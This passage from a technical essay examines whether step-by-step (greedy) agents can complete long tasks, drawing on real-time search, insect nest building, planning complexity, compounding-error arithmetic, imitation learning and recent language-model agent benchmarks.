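An agent can also start with a poor score and improve it while it works. Richard Korf published a method for this in 1990, called Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*). The agent has an estimate h of the remaining cost from each state, which may be wrong. Bulitko and Lee (2011), in *Learning in Real-Time Search*, describe the simplest version:

1. For each neighbouring state, add the cost of moving there to that state's h.
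2. If the lowest sum is greater than the current state's h, raise h to that sum.
3. Move to the neighbour with the lowest sum.

An example in *On Backtracking in Real-time Heuristic Search* (2009) has four states in a row, A–B–C–D. Each move costs 1, the goal is A and the agent starts at C. The initial estimates are 0 for A, 1 for B, 1 for C and 0.7 for D. Following the rule by hand gives:

| Current state | Sum through the left neighbour | Sum through the right neighbour | Updated estimate | Next state |
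|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 | C = 1.7 | D |
| D | 1 + 1.7 = 2.7 | none | D = 2.7 | C |
| C | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 | C = 2 | B |
| B | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | B = 1 | A |

The estimate for D is too low, so the agent first walks away from the goal. At D it corrects the estimate and turns back. The first attempt takes four moves, but a second would take only two.

Korf proved that LRTA* always reaches a goal if there are finitely many states, every move has a positive length and the goal is reachable from every state. The last condition rules out dead ends. The agent can't go round in circles forever, because circling keeps raising its estimates of the distance to the goal until a way out looks shorter. If the initial estimates are never too high, repeated attempts eventually lead to a shortest route.

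This learning can require a lot of movement. Bulitko and Lee compared LRTA* with A*, which plans a complete route before moving, on 1,000 route-finding problems using game maps initially unknown to the agents. LRTA* chose its first move in 0.05 milliseconds, while A* took 3.09. But the average distance traveled over all the attempts needed to settle on a final route was 9,346 for LRTA* and 159 for A*. Much of this came from moving back and forth in areas where the estimates were too low. Looking nine moves ahead instead of one reduced the distance to 4,423.

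An agent repairing software could learn in a similar way by recording which approaches had failed. This would work only if the agent could undo its failed attempts and each one took little time and compute.

### Nests without blueprints

Insects build complicated structures by responding to what is already there. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this *stigmergy* in 1959. Theraulaz and Bonabeau, in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, describe his account of how termites build pillars. At first the workers drop pellets of soil at random. Once a heap is large enough, its scent attracts workers, who add more pellets and strengthen the scent. If there are too few workers, the scent fades between visits and no pillar forms.

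According to *Modern termites inherited the potential of collective construction from their common ancestor*, several observations cast doubt on the role of scent in termite construction. *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* reports that there is still no consensus on the exact cue that prompts termites to build. It also notes that termites use individual memory, although biologists don't think this is enough to explain the nests.

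Wasps show more clearly how a half-built structure can determine the next step. Paper wasps add six-sided cells to a comb, and a possible site for a new cell may already have one, two or three walls. Theraulaz and Bonabeau report that wasps in real colonies are about ten times as likely to build at a site with three walls as at one with two (probabilities of 0.55 and 0.057). In a simulation that always filled both kinds of site, the comb grew uneven lobes. When the simulation used the measured probabilities, the comb came out round, although neither rule specified the comb's overall shape.

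In *Modelling the Collective Building of Complex Architectures in Social Insects*, Theraulaz and Bonabeau (1995) simulated builders that moved at random through a three-dimensional grid and laid bricks. The builders did not communicate and had no blueprint or other representation of the whole nest. They followed rules that each specified which type of brick to lay when they met a given arrangement of nearby bricks. In examples from the researchers' later history of stigmergy, 12 to 39 such rules were enough to produce structures resembling the nests of particular wasp species.

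Finding those rules was much harder than following them. In the hexagonal version, each of 20 neighbouring cells could be empty or hold one of two types of brick, which allows about 3.5 billion arrangements. Random sets of rules produced nothing interesting, so the researchers worked backwards from natural nests. They also found that an arrangement triggering one stage of building must not appear during another.

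An animal that builds by following one cue at a time can repeat earlier steps if damage recreates an earlier cue. One solitary mud wasp builds a curved funnel over its nest hole in five stages, each of which provides the cue for the next. The wasp stops after the fifth stage because no cue is left. In 1978, a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage. The hole resembled the nest entrance that normally triggers the first stage. The wasp examined the damage several times and then built a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first.

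Under normal conditions, relying on the partly built nest lets individuals leave or join at any point and still do the right thing for that stage, as *The significance of building behavior in the evolution of animal architecture* notes. The nest records their progress, so the builders don't need to know who did the earlier work.

In all these cases, a local choice is enough because the score, the rule or the environment supplies long-run information. A programmer may calculate the score or choose the direction of the Hanoi cycle, while evolution shaped the wasp's responses. LRTA* gathers the information as it moves, and a matroid's structure ensures that taking the best available element at each step gives the best total. In the code migration, the list of remaining files and the failing tests can provide this information. The agent then needs little foresight, as long as those cues keep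 leading it to useful edits.

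## On which problems does choosing only the next step fail?

Choosing step by step fails when the step that looks best now makes the rest of the task longer or impossible. Suppose coins come in values of 1, 3 and 4, and a cashier has to pay out 6 with as few coins as possible. A cashier who always takes the largest coin that fits uses three coins (4, 1 and 1), although two 3s would be enough.

Choosing only the next step can fail when a step's benefit comes later and the score used to choose steps misses it. Suppose a cashier must pay 6 in as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4, and always picks the coin that leaves the least to pay. The cashier starts with a 4, leaving 2, which takes two more coins. Starting with a 3 would leave 3, which takes only one more. A score that counted the coins still needed would choose correctly, one coin at a time. Similarly, someone in a maze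 who always walks towards the exit can go wrong if the only route first leads away from it.

If there are no 1s, the rule that previously wasted one coin fails completely. A cashier who starts with the 4 still owes 2 and has no coin that fits. If the customer keeps every coin, the cashier has reached a *dead end*, a state from which nobody can complete the task.

### Goals that interfere with each other

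The Sussman anomaly is a three-block puzzle that Allen Brown proposed and Gerald Sussman made well known. Block C starts on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent moves one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top.

If the agent splits the goal into its natural parts, "A on B" and "B on C", achieving either part first causes trouble. If it starts with A on B, it moves C to the table and A onto B, but then has to take A off again before it can move B. If it starts with B on C, it needs only one move, but C is still on A, so it has to take B off again to free A.

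A myopic agent may never finish. Suppose it scores each move by how many parts of the goal are true immediately afterwards:

| First move | Parts of the goal true afterwards |
|---|---|
| B onto C | 1 |
| C onto B | 0 |
| C onto the table | 0 |

The agent puts B on C. Its only legal move is then to put B back on the table, which restores the starting position, so it repeats these two moves forever. The shortest solution is to move C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B, but the first of these moves scores 0.

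Gupta and Nau (1992) showed in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that a better rule solves the puzzle without looking ahead. A block is settled only if it and everything beneath it are already where the goal requires. Whenever a move would settle a block, the agent makes it. Putting B on C at the start settles nothing, because C is in the wrong place. Moving C to the table settles C, and the agent can then settle B and A. The agent chooses one move at a time, but it needs a description of the finished tower to apply the rule.

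Sometimes no available move puts a block in its final position. Suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Each block is in the other's way, which Gupta and Nau call a deadlock, so the agent has to put one of them on the table temporarily. Either will do here, but the choice matters when several deadlocks overlap. In one of their examples, moving block J to the table looks best because it resolves three deadlocks, while moving A, D or G resolves only two. But every plan that puts J on the table takes at least 16 moves, and the shortest plan takes 15. A, D and G have to go to the table anyway, after which J no longer needs to.

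### Finding a plan and finding the shortest plan

When Gupta and Nau's agent reaches a deadlock, it can put any of the deadlocked blocks on the table and continue. It always finishes a solvable puzzle and never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves. But Gupta and Nau proved that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty comes from choosing the smallest set of blocks that will resolve all the deadlocks.

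This distinction matters for long jobs because people often need a finished result but not the shortest route to it. A company that wants its code moved to a new library will rarely mind if the agent makes 320 edits when 300 would have been enough.

For planning problems in general, even finding out whether a plan exists can be hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that this decision is PSPACE-complete for problems written as facts and operators, in the style that Fikes and Nilsson introduced for the robot Shakey. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and computer scientists generally assume that they are harder than NP-complete ones.

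Bylander shows that a program can check whether a plan exists using limited memory. With n facts, each true or false, there are 2ⁿ possible states, and a shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps because it never visits a state twice. The program can try every possible halfway state, check each half separately, and keep halving until only single steps are left. With 30 facts, a plan could have up to about a billion steps, but the program would reach single steps after 30 halvings and would need to store only about 30 states at once. The search could still take an impractically long time.

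Bylander showed that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE by translating computer programs into planning problems. For any program that runs in limited memory, he could write operators that imitate it step by step, so that a plan exists exactly when the program accepts its input. This works even when each operator has only two preconditions and changes only two facts.

Under the usual assumptions, these results rule out a method that solves every planning problem quickly. Bylander points out that they hold whether a planner is deliberative or reactive. They therefore give no reason to prefer an agent that looks ahead, since it too would take impractically long on the hardest problems.

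Worst-case results don't show how often hard cases come up in ordinary work. Bylander found several restricted classes of problem that a program can always solve efficiently, including one that contains a slightly modified blocks world. He also cites his earlier finding that most planning problems are easy under certain assumptions about how they arise. Ordinary jobs may be easier still, because people often organise work to make it manageable. For example, programmers divide code into modules partly so that they can change one without working out the effects on all the others.

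### Dead ends

Every move in the blocks world is reversible, so a poor choice can delay reaching the goal but never makes it unreachable. Bylander also considered problems in which operators can make facts true but never false. Plans for these problems are short, since each useful step adds at least one fact, but deciding whether a plan exists is still NP-complete.

In his proof, the agent has to set several variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, and it can't change a setting later. Suppose two of the conditions are "x is true or y is true" and "x is false or y is true". An agent that sets y to false hasn't yet broken either condition, but it has reached a dead end, because the first condition now requires x to be true and the second requires it to be false. This conflict is easy to see with two variables, but nobody knows an efficient way to detect every such conflict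 among hundreds.

A state is a dead end exactly when no plan leads from it to the goal, so recognising every dead end is as hard as deciding whether a plan exists, which Bylander proved PSPACE-complete. An agent that never looks ahead would have to recognise dead ends from its learned scores alone whenever it took an irreversible step.

Planning programs often rely on estimates instead. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works*, a study of 30 standard planning domains, examines one such estimate: the length of the shortest plan in a simplified world where actions never make a fact false. In the Sussman anomaly, this estimate is 3 at the start, 2 after the agent moves C to the table and 3 after either of the other first moves, so an agent that picks the lowest value starts correctly. But the estimate is a rough form of lookahead, because the program has to work out a simplified plan to obtain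 it.

If there is no plan even in the simplified world, the real task is impossible. But the estimate can miss other dead ends. Suppose a van has only enough fuel to reach one of two towns but must deliver a parcel to each. In the simplified world it never runs out of fuel, so the task appears possible. Hoffmann (2011) sorts well-known planning domains into four groups: those where every move is reversible, those where irreversible moves are harmless, those where the estimate recognises all dead ends, and those where it misses some. A step-by-step agent using this estimate is most at risk in the last group.

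Software agents can avoid some dead ends by saving their work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records checkpoints of both the agent's context and its working environment. The agent can return to an earlier checkpoint and try again with information from the failed attempt. The system has to restore both because an early error can affect the agent's later reasoning as well as its files. It can't reverse actions such as sending an email or making a payment.

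Evaluators can also design tests so that mistakes can't be undone. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), an agent's attempt ends as soon as it tries an action whose preconditions don't hold. Ten of the 50 tasks have no solution, so the agent also has to recognise when it can't reach the goal.

Early mistakes can do more harm as a task goes on, even when they don't lead to an immediate dead end. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had language-model agents run a start-up for a simulated year, over hundreds of turns. The agents chose contracts and managed employees while the payroll grew and some clients acted against their interests. Only three of 12 models consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they started with. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, finished with an average of $1.27 million. These results show that many agents handle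 delayed consequences badly, but they don't show that choosing only the next step is the cause. An agent could also lose money by misjudging its clients or, as He and colleagues observed, by taking on too much at once.

### Three theorems about greedy agents

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that language-model agents fail at long tasks because step-by-step reasoning is a form of greedy choice. They represent the agent as taking whichever action a has the highest score û(s, a) in its current state s, and they prove three propositions:

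- **Greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad.** Suppose the score prefers action a to action b. Wang and colleagues construct an environment in which a leads to no reward, while b leads to a reward of M one step later. The greedy agent gets 0 where it could have had M, and M can be any size.
- **Keeping more options doesn't solve the problem.** Beam search keeps the B partial sequences with the highest total scores. If there are B + 1 decoy actions with a score of 1 and the good action has a score of 0, the search discards the good action before it can find the reward.
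- **A little lookahead can solve it.** In the first environment, an agent that simulates what follows each action discovers the reward behind b and chooses correctly.

The proofs of the first two propositions are sound, but both rely on a score that need not reflect long-run results. In the first, Wang and colleagues take the score as given and then place the reward after the lower-ranked action, b. Under the optimal action values Q* for that environment, b would have a value of M and a would have a value of 0. An agent using Q* would choose b without looking ahead, since greedy choice on Q* is always optimal. The theorem therefore applies to myopic selection but not to a local policy that has learned accurate long-run values. It could apply to a trained agent in unfamiliar surroundings, where its learned values may be wrong.

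The third proposition is that any policy based only on step-by-step scores gets zero reward in these environments, but the proof covers only scores that prefer the decoy. A policy whose score preferred b would earn M. The "one-step" lookahead in the proof also adds up the rewards from two moves. The paper's appendix defines one-step lookahead as counting only the first move, for which both actions earn 0. Under that definition, the agent would break the tie with the original score and choose the decoy, so it needs to look two steps ahead to choose correctly.

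The same appendix proves that limited lookahead can fail in a similar way. Suppose a task lasts H steps, the agent looks k steps ahead, and the largest possible reward for one step is R. In the worst case, the agent loses at least

R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 100 steps, an agent that looks 4 steps ahead can miss 19 such rewards. One that looks 9 steps ahead can still miss 9, because each reward may lie just beyond the point where it stops looking.

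It is also doubtful whether the theorems' greedy agent represents how language models reason in general. Before editing a shared module, a model may write that the change will break sixty tests but make the remaining work easier. If it chooses the edit for that reason, it is using lookahead, even though it takes one action at a time.

### Traps in a knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues tested their account with questions that an agent answers by following links in a knowledge graph, a network of facts about people, places and other things. To find the birthplace of a film's director, for instance, the agent would follow one link from the film to the director and another to the birthplace. They gave the agent part of a graph that always contained a path to the answer, so missing information couldn't explain a failure. By default they used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

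They looked for *myopic traps* among the possible first steps. A trap had to be one of the highest-scoring steps but lead somewhere much worse than an available alternative, such as a region from which the agent couldn't reach the answer. They compared single-step choice, beam search with eight paths, two-step lookahead and FLARE, their own planning method:

| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Two-step lookahead | FLARE |
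|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search chose traps more often than single-step choice did. This fits the second theorem, because keeping more paths doesn't help if the same misleading score ranks them all.

The researchers also forced every method to take the same kind of first step. All the methods performed equally well when that step was correct, and all failed when it led into a trap. The researchers concluded that early mistakes were the main cause of the differences between methods, but gave no figures for this experiment.

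The trap rates don't show how often local scores mislead agents in ordinary work, because the researchers counted a step as a trap only if the score ranked it highly. The tasks were also short. Questions usually require one or two links in one set and two to four in another, whereas moving a code base to a new library can take several hundred steps. Path-star graphs, in which several arms leave one point and only one reaches the target, test more cleanly whether a model can learn to make the right first choice.

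### What explicit search added

FLARE searches ahead before every action. The language model proposes up to eight actions, and the program runs 16 simulations of up to three steps each. The model then compares the simulated sequences, and the program uses these comparisons to score the first actions. The agent takes the action with the best score and searches again from the new state.

Wang and colleagues tested FLARE with four language models in two existing agent designs. The average percentages of correct answers were:

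| Question set | Single step | Beam search | Two-step lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 59.8 | 63.3 | 66.5 | 71.8 |
| WebQSP | 78.2 | 81.8 | 84.7 | 89.9 |
| GrailQA | 76.5 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 87.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat the much stronger GPT-4o with single-step choice in five of six comparisons and trailed it by 0.1 percentage points in the sixth. Search can therefore make up for a weaker model on these questions.

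But the search relied on good judgement about individual steps. When the researchers stopped the model from narrowing down the possible actions, average accuracy fell from 74.9% to 69.5%. FLARE had to process about three times as much text to recover the lost accuracy, because more of its search went to unpromising actions.

Among 50 failed attempts reviewed for each method on each question set, most failures with single-step choice and beam search began with an attractive but harmful early step. This happened less often with FLARE, which failed mainly by looping or stopping too soon.

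In a separate test, the agents attempted 200 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation where some plausible actions lead to dead ends. A ReAct agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 61.3% of the tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4%, a difference of less than one task. It nearly matched FLARE's explicit search, which counts against Wang and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning leaves the basic limitation in place. However, they credit the trained agent with partial lookahead, so its result doesn't show how well training would work without any.

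## Do small errors doom long chains of steps?

Even an agent that nearly always picks a good next step may fail at a long job, because small chances of error accumulate. Suppose an agent gets each step wrong with probability ε, and one wrong step ruins the job. Its chance of completing n steps is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

An agent that is 99% accurate per step completes 10 steps about 90% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. It completes 1,000 steps less than once in 20,000 attempts.

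The best-known advocate of this argument is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who presented a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" at a debate at New York University in 2023. An autoregressive model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, reading its own earlier output before producing the next. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of a model with a 1% chance of error per token, which has an over 86% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens.

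The argument relies on three assumptions, and the job of moving a code base to a new library shows how each can fail:

- **Errors are independent and equally likely at every step.** But an agent that misunderstands the new library may repeat the same mistake in every file.
- **The agent never recovers.** In practice, a failed test often leads it to correct the edit it has just made.
- **Every step is essential.** A badly worded comment does no harm to the finished code.

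The formula also applies to agents that plan. An agent that follows a perfect plan of 100 steps still fails 63% of the time if it carries out each step with 99% accuracy and can't correct itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore treat compounding errors as a failure to execute a plan. They suggest that a program around the model might prevent this failure by checking for errors and backtracking.

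The same arithmetic makes small improvements in per-step accuracy valuable. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate the number of steps at which success falls to one half as ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε), where ε is the error rate per step. This gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

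### Learning from an expert who rarely errs

In imitation learning, a program learns a policy from records of an expert at work. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains it to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. A program that learns to drive this way may drift towards the edge of the road, where the expert never went. It then has no examples of how to steer back, so one error leads to others.

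Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Suppose a job has H steps, and the program errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Over the whole job it leaves the expert's path with a probability of about εH, on average halfway through. In the worst case it gets every later step wrong, so the expected loss is about

εH × H/2

The average loss grows with the square of the length of the job. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the program loses half a step on average in a 100-step job, but about 50 steps in a 1,000-step job.

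Ross and colleagues published a remedy called DAgger in 2011. The program does the job itself, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The program then trains on these labels and tries again. Its training data therefore include the situations its own mistakes create.

How much this helps depends on μ, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately. The bound on DAgger's loss grows with μH. If the expert can always recover in a few steps, μ stays small and the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the job. But μ may be as large as H if a wrong action can lead to a dead end, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than the old one.

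Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning doesn't have to suffer the quadratic loss. Their version trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a program more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Developers use the same loss to train language models on text. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the program's expected shortfall is at most

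8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward for a job, |Π| is the number of policies the program could learn, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length H doesn't appear in the formula. If a finished job scores 1 and an unfinished one 0, R is 1 at any length, so longer jobs don't require more demonstrations. If every step earns a reward, R grows in proportion to H, and so does the shortfall.

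The proof compares whole attempts instead of single steps. The program and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in an attempt is the same whichever of them is acting. The expert's records are therefore enough to estimate it.

This result doesn't contradict (1 − ε)ⁿ. A demonstration ten times as long contains ten times as many examples, from which the program can learn a correspondingly smaller ε. The guarantee doesn't cover long jobs if the agent has seen only short ones. It also requires that the program use one policy throughout the job and that the expert's policy be among those the program can learn. If the expert's choices are partly random and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the length.

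In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall did not increase with task length. They acknowledge that cloning is probably unstable in some practical settings, for reasons the usual assumptions are too coarse to capture.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce errors at every step while a system was working. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In earlier tests, models that had to produce the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, and their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

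MAKER handles each move separately:

1. The program gives a language model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
2. The program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. It doesn't try to repair these replies, because they often come from confused reasoning.
3. It asks the same question repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
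4. It passes the winning position and move to a fresh call, which sees none of the earlier work.

To estimate the chance of success, Meyerson and colleagues assume that a right answer with probability p competes against a single wrong one. The right answer wins the vote with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ), so the chance of getting all s steps right is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With p = 0.99 and a million steps, this gives:

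| Required lead, k | Chance that a vote picks the wrong answer | Chance of a faultless run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so the lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But if each call had to produce several moves, the cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call, because different calls would seldom produce the same whole sequence.

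For the full run, the researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that gave a wrong answer in about one of every thousand short replies. They set k = 3, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The formula treats errors as independent, which was only approximately true. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, two runs of the model had no errors in common. But in the full run, the first two replies were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict, especially when the program accepted long or badly formatted replies. One step needed 18 votes because several replies mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one at any step, extra votes make failure more likely.

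Every prompt contained the strategy, a fixed rule that alternates between moving the smallest disk and moving one of the others. The run therefore tests whether models can execute a strategy rather than discover it, as Meyerson and colleagues intended. They report that models often suggest this strategy when they aren't given one, but the puzzle is so famous that the models may be recalling it.

MAKER needs a job that someone has already divided into steps the model usually gets right, and few jobs come in that form. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also had the model divide up the work itself. With enough votes, this system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% accuracy with six-digit numbers. But multiplication has a standard method, so this is only limited progress towards handling jobs that nobody knows how to divide.

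### When a model reads its own mistakes

Each call in MAKER starts with a clean record, whereas most agents read much of their earlier work before each step. Sinha and colleagues tested how that history affects accuracy. They gave models a dictionary that matched five-letter words with whole numbers. In each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the knowledge and the plan.

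Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of having made no errors fall below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall that low. Accuracy fell from turn to turn, even though the researchers counted an update as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

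The researchers then edited the histories to contain different proportions of wrong answers. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the next answer became. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and found that larger models were no less susceptible to it. They suggest it comes from training models to produce likely continuations, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

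Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to imitate their context. Leaving the reasoning from earlier turns out of their history may also have helped. For other models, deleting old turns reduced the problem, which supports MAKER's use of fresh calls. Telling the models to check their own answers did not fully solve it.

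Reasoning also let models do many more additions in one reply. With accuracy of at least 80%, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning first, could add no more than six. A majority vote over several replies helped only slightly, perhaps because each vote covered a long sum instead of a single addition.

If a model imitates its own mistakes, (1 − ε)ⁿ overestimates its chance of success when ε is its error rate on the first step. But these experiments don't show how often such a model would fail at ordinary work, because correcting an earlier total earned no credit.

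### Do agents have a half-life?

METR's time horizons can be used to check whether errors compound in more realistic tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a human would need. Its 50% time horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

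This model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Requiring a 99% success rate would limit Claude to tasks of less than a minute.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People's success declined more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant hazard, they would have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but they completed more than 20%. This could mean that people are better at correcting mistakes, or that METR's figures combined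 people of different abilities.

Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes his newer conclusion that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". It also reports a 2026 analysis in which Hamilton used a shape parameter that is 1 for a constant hazard and below 1 for a declining one. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

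But Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish that the hazard declines within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the rest:

| Task length | Success on harder tasks | Success on easier tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |

If all tasks had the same constant hazard, doubling the length would square the success rate, from 58% to 34%. The actual average is 45%, so the hazard appears to decline even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

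Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, succeeding twice in a row at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty (45% in the example). If two successes at one hour are more common than one success at two hours, the hazard rises during the task.

When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a declining hazard. For five leading models in METR's older task collection, the results suggested a rising hazard. In the newer collection, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, which METR's data can't confirm. If human time is only loosely related to difficulty for models, the hazard could appear to rise when it doesn't.

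Results from repeated attempts are another reason to doubt that random slips explain most failures. In an analysis that Zhao cites, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, whereas independent attempts would have done so about 60% of the time. This suggests that many failures occur on tasks the agent can almost never do. If the agent lacks a skill or idea that such a task requires, being more careful at each step won't help much.

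### What makes an error recoverable

When random slips cause the failures, an agent's success depends heavily on how many it repairs. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong but fixes 90% of those errors before they do lasting harm. Its effective error rate is then 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Over 1,000 steps, that chance falls back to 37%, so longer tasks require better repair as well as fewer mistakes.

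An agent can fix an error only if something reveals it. In the code migration, a failing test shows that an edit broke something, and often shows where. If an edit changes how the program rounds payments and no test covers rounding, the agent may finish the job without noticing the mistake.

The agent also has to work out what went wrong. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, describe an agent that had to settle a dinner bill through a simulated payment app. The app rejected its requests because it hadn't logged in. Running as an ordinary ReAct agent, it saw this error many times but never found the fix. It switched between forbidden requests, badly formed log-in attempts and documentation searches until it ran out of steps.

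Liu and colleagues added a stack of goals, with the user's task at the bottom and the current subgoal on top. At certain points, such as after a failure, the model checks whether the current subgoal is feasible and serves the task. After two failures in a row, it also diagnoses the cause. In the payment task, the model responded to the first rejection by adding "log in" to the top of the stack, and it then completed the task.

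On 417 difficult tasks involving everyday apps, this method raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 8.6% to 30.7%, but used about twice as much text per attempt. The gain was 3.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and only 1.4 for GPT-4o. When the researchers kept the goal stack but removed either the checks or the diagnosis, success fell, in several cases below the ordinary ReAct agent's rate. Storing goals is therefore not enough for an agent to recover from errors, and some models recover almost as well without a separate goal stack.

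The method can remove a bad subgoal from the stack, but it can't reverse an action such as a payment, so the agent has to catch those errors before acting. MAKER catches errors this way by voting before each move. A payment agent could do the same with several times the compute, as long as the correct payment was its most common answer.

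## Can a model trained to pick the next step learn to look ahead internally?

A language model produces one token at a time, but before each token, the input passes through dozens of layers of computation. Each layer produces internal values called *activations*, which could represent a word that the model will write ten tokens later, or a file that an agent will edit only after editing two others. A model that chooses only its next step may therefore have already worked out several later ones.

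The output format doesn't rule this out. The probability of a whole answer r₁, r₂, …, rₙ to a prompt p is a product of next-token probabilities:

Pr(r₁, …, rₙ | p) = Pr(r₁ | p) × Pr(r₂ | p, r₁) × … × Pr(rₙ | p, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a sufficiently powerful next-token predictor could reproduce any set of answers, including an expert planner's. But it may have to foresee the rest of the answer to get the first token right, and it's unclear whether ordinary training teaches it to do this.

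### One hard choice

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small test. In a *path-star graph*, several arms leave a central node and only one of them ends at the goal. Suppose the centre is node 1 and the arms are:

- 1 → 6 → 3 → 9
- 1 → 4 → 8 → 2
- 1 → 7 → 5 → 10

The model is given the arrows in a random order (8→2, 1→7, 3→9, 1→6, 5→10, 4→8, 1→4, 6→3, 7→5), followed by the start, 1, and the goal, 9. It has to write the path 1, 6, 3, 9. The steps after 6 are easy because only one arrow leaves each node. But three arrows leave node 1, and choosing the right one requires looking further ahead. The simplest method is to work backwards from 9, since 3 leads to 9, 6 leads to 3, and 1 leads to 6. The model has to do this before it writes the 6, and *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) notes that this single token requires more lookahead when the paths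 from the start are longer.

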